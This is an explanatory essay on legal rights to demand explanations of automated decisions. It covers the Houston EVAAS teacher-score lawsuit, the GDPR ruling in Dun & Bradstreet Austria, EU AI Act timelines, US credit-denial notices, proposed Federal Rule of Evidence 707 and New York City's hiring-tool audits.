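An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has to accept its terms. Some laws require a company or public body to answer questions, but they differ in who may ask, what the answer must cover and what happens if it doesn't answer.

### The Houston teachers' scores

In 2014 a teachers' union sued the Houston school district on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reported. The district was rating teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compares how much a teacher's students improve on standardised tests with the state average, then divides the result by its standard error:

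Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher who scored −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one who scored −1.99, although the union's expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS kept its formulas and code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores or hired anyone to do so. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but still couldn't reproduce the scores. To correct a mistake in one teacher's score, the district would have had to pay SAS to repeat the whole analysis, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

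The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, and a teacher's contract can count as property. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. Smith found the teachers' position similar and let their claim proceed. He didn't think SAS had to reveal anything. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

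Smith dismissed all the other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the union's own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The successful claim was only about whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data, so it covered part of how the system works but not whether anyone had properly evaluated it.

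The two sides settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently test or challenge, according to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reposted. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Fourteenth Amendment doesn't apply to a private bank. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court accepted a secret score partly because it was only one factor in sentencing. Houston made a similar argument, but Smith didn't believe that a hearing officer could ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

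### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, people can also demand answers from private companies. When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation that controls the data normally has a month to reply. If it doesn't reply, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and the authority can fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

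In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. An automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new.

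CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the result that had lost her the contract.

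In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

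The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the applicant with two missed payments that it would still have refused the loan with one missed payment (a 33 percent risk) but would have approved it with none. This requires only black-box access, so the bank could give such an answer even if it used a neural network.

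The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but does not match how the decision was made. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why "equal weighting" gave one result and the real check another. The expert had proposed giving CK the means to verify the explanation herself, but the Court did not do so. She has a separate right to see the personal data and check that they are correct.

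A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exception. In Houston, by contrast, SAS kept its trade secret and the district lost the use of the scores.

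The right also applies to companies that only supply a score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore can't refuse to answer on the grounds that the phone company made the final decision. But if a loan officer seriously considers a score along with other evidence and sometimes departs from it, this part of the GDPR may not cover the decision.

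### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act mainly sets out what developers and deployers must do before anyone complains. It treats AI as high-risk in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in regulated products such as medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The dates below reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most duties for high-risk systems.

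| Duty | Who must answer | Who gets the answer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | The same dates |
| Notice that a high-risk system helps make a decision | Deployer | Person affected | 2 December 2027 |
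| Explanation of a decision | Deployer | Person affected | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is doubtful |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | Model's developer | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Tests for serious risks and reports of serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission and, for incidents, national authorities | The same dates as the row above |

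The technical documentation covers all three questions. It has to describe the system's general logic and main design choices, its training data, how the provider tested it and its intended purpose. The public has no right to read it. Deployers get less detail, but their instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. A bank would learn from them whether the vendor had tested its loan model on people with seasonal incomes, if the vendor knew that such incomes affected the results.

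Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if a person made the decision with the system's help. The amendment didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. A bank that received a request for an explanation today could argue that it has no high-risk system yet.

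If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. A bank that starts using a loan model in 2027 could therefore keep it for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a city using a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check could rely on the exemption only until then.

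EU lawmakers justified the postponement partly by the lack of technical standards telling companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the duties on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment delayed them without fixing that problem. A delay is reasonable if companies don't know what the law requires, but that doesn't explain why systems launched during the delay should remain exempt afterwards.

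Developers of general-purpose models didn't get the same postponement. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is entitled to documentation of the model's abilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

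Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office also supervises some complete products, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. Under the amended Act, the Office can order these companies to explain their systems and provide access to them, inspect their premises and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection or a formal demand for information may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

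The penalty for ignoring a refused applicant is less certain. Article 86 isn't on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, so for most deployers each country decides the penalty.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American loan applicants have had a right to know why they were refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender must respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, however complicated the model it used. Saying that the applicant's score was too low or that the decision followed internal policy isn't enough. If the lender uses a standard checklist and the real reason isn't on it, the lender can't tick the nearest one instead.

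The official commentary on the regulation accepts several ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with the average applicant, factor by factor. Suppose the bank's average applicant has missed 0.5 payments, has debts worth 30 percent of a year's income and has spent six years in the same job. The refused applicant has two missed payments, debts of 40 percent and five years in the job. The differences raise z by these amounts:

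- missed payments: 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.2
- debt: 2.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.25
- years in job: −0.1 × (5 − 6) = 0.1

The bank should therefore list missed payments first. For a linear formula, SHAP does the same calculation. A lender might use SHAP itself for a neural network, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that applicants can't always tell from the largest contribution what to change. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against them, so the notice covers only part of how the model works and nothing about its evaluation.

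If a lender doesn't send a proper notice, the applicant can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but the losses from a vague letter may be hard to prove.

### AI output as evidence in court

Someone facing AI output in a US federal trial can already demand proof that it is reliable if an expert witness relies on it, because Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires experts to use reliable methods. But the rules leave a gap for witnesses who aren't experts. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

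A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. If the party couldn't, the judge would exclude the output, so the party would have a strong incentive to answer questions about the system.

The advisory committee revised its draft rule in May 2026 after mixed public comments. Under the revised draft, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent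 evaluators have access to it.

The note also argues that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. This is close to London's view that good testing can make up for a missing explanation, although whoever wants to use the output still has to show that it is reliable. The approach seems a sensible compromise for a program that compares faces, since researchers can test it on thousands of pairs of photographs with known answers. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's opinion about who committed a particular crime, because nobody has a set of similar cases on which to test it.

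Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee decided not to advance even its revised draft, and its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

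### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of 200 women and 100 of 400 men, the rates are 20 and 25 percent, and women's "impact ratio" is 20/25, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the auditor to test whether the tool picks good employees, so a program that chose candidates at random would probably have impact ratios close to 1.

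*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without audit reports didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools don't assist decisions enough to be covered. An outsider can't tell which, because the employer makes that judgement and doesn't have to publish it.

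The city has done little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer might reasonably choose to risk a fine rather than publish an embarrassing audit.

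### State laws on frontier models and Canada's rule for banks

Laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to inform the public and state officials, without giving individuals a right to ask. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

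Most of this concerns evaluation and intended use, and none of it requires a developer to explain how a model reaches its outputs. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes a misleading risk report now faces a legal penalty as well as damage to its reputation.

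New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and under the terms agreed then, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws are binding, unlike the White House accord.

From 1 May 2027, Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will expect each bank and insurer it regulates to keep an inventory of its models, rate each model's risk, have someone other than the developer review it, and monitor it in use. These expectations, published in September 2025 as Guideline E-23 on model risk, cover AI and models bought from vendors. A Canadian bank that relied on scores it had never checked, as the Houston school district did, would have to explain that to the regulator.

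Under the guideline, the regulator can ask how a model works, how the bank tested it and what the bank approved it for. The guideline isn't a statute, but the regulator can supervise an institution more closely for ignoring it. It doesn't give a borrower who is refused a loan any right to an answer.

### Whether a right to an answer helps the person who asks

Ananny and Crawford's worry that disclosure burdens individuals applies strongly to these rights. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the European judgment, and the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her. Hardly anyone would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. Most people also can't tell whether an explanation is true, and a company can meet many of the formal requirements with a standard letter.

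The main reply is that an explanation gives people something to contest. An applicant who learns that the bank counted two missed payments can prove that one of them was somebody else's. The Court of Justice bases the right to an explanation on this purpose, because people can't effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. By persisting, CK also exposed an apparent contradiction between what the company told her and what it told the phone operator, which a test of the model's accuracy wouldn't have found.

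The reply is much stronger when an organisation faces consequences for failing to answer. Nine Houston teachers, backed by a union with more than 6,100 members, ended a practice that threatened teachers throughout the district. They succeeded because the district couldn't keep dismissing people over scores they couldn't check. Excluding unproven AI output from a trial would work in a similar way. In New York City, by contrast, a job candidate who gets no notice may never learn that the employer used a tool they could complain about, and the employer can keep using it.

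Regulators can take over some of the burden, because they have investigators and can examine many cases together. They may not know where to look, but a complaint like CK's can give them a starting point. CK can ask Dun & Bradstreet only about herself, while Austria's data protection authority can use the GDPR to demand the information it needs, including whether the company gave other people the same account of "equal weighting". But a regulator can also give up the task, as the US government's decision to end the HTI-1 duties for hospital software shows.
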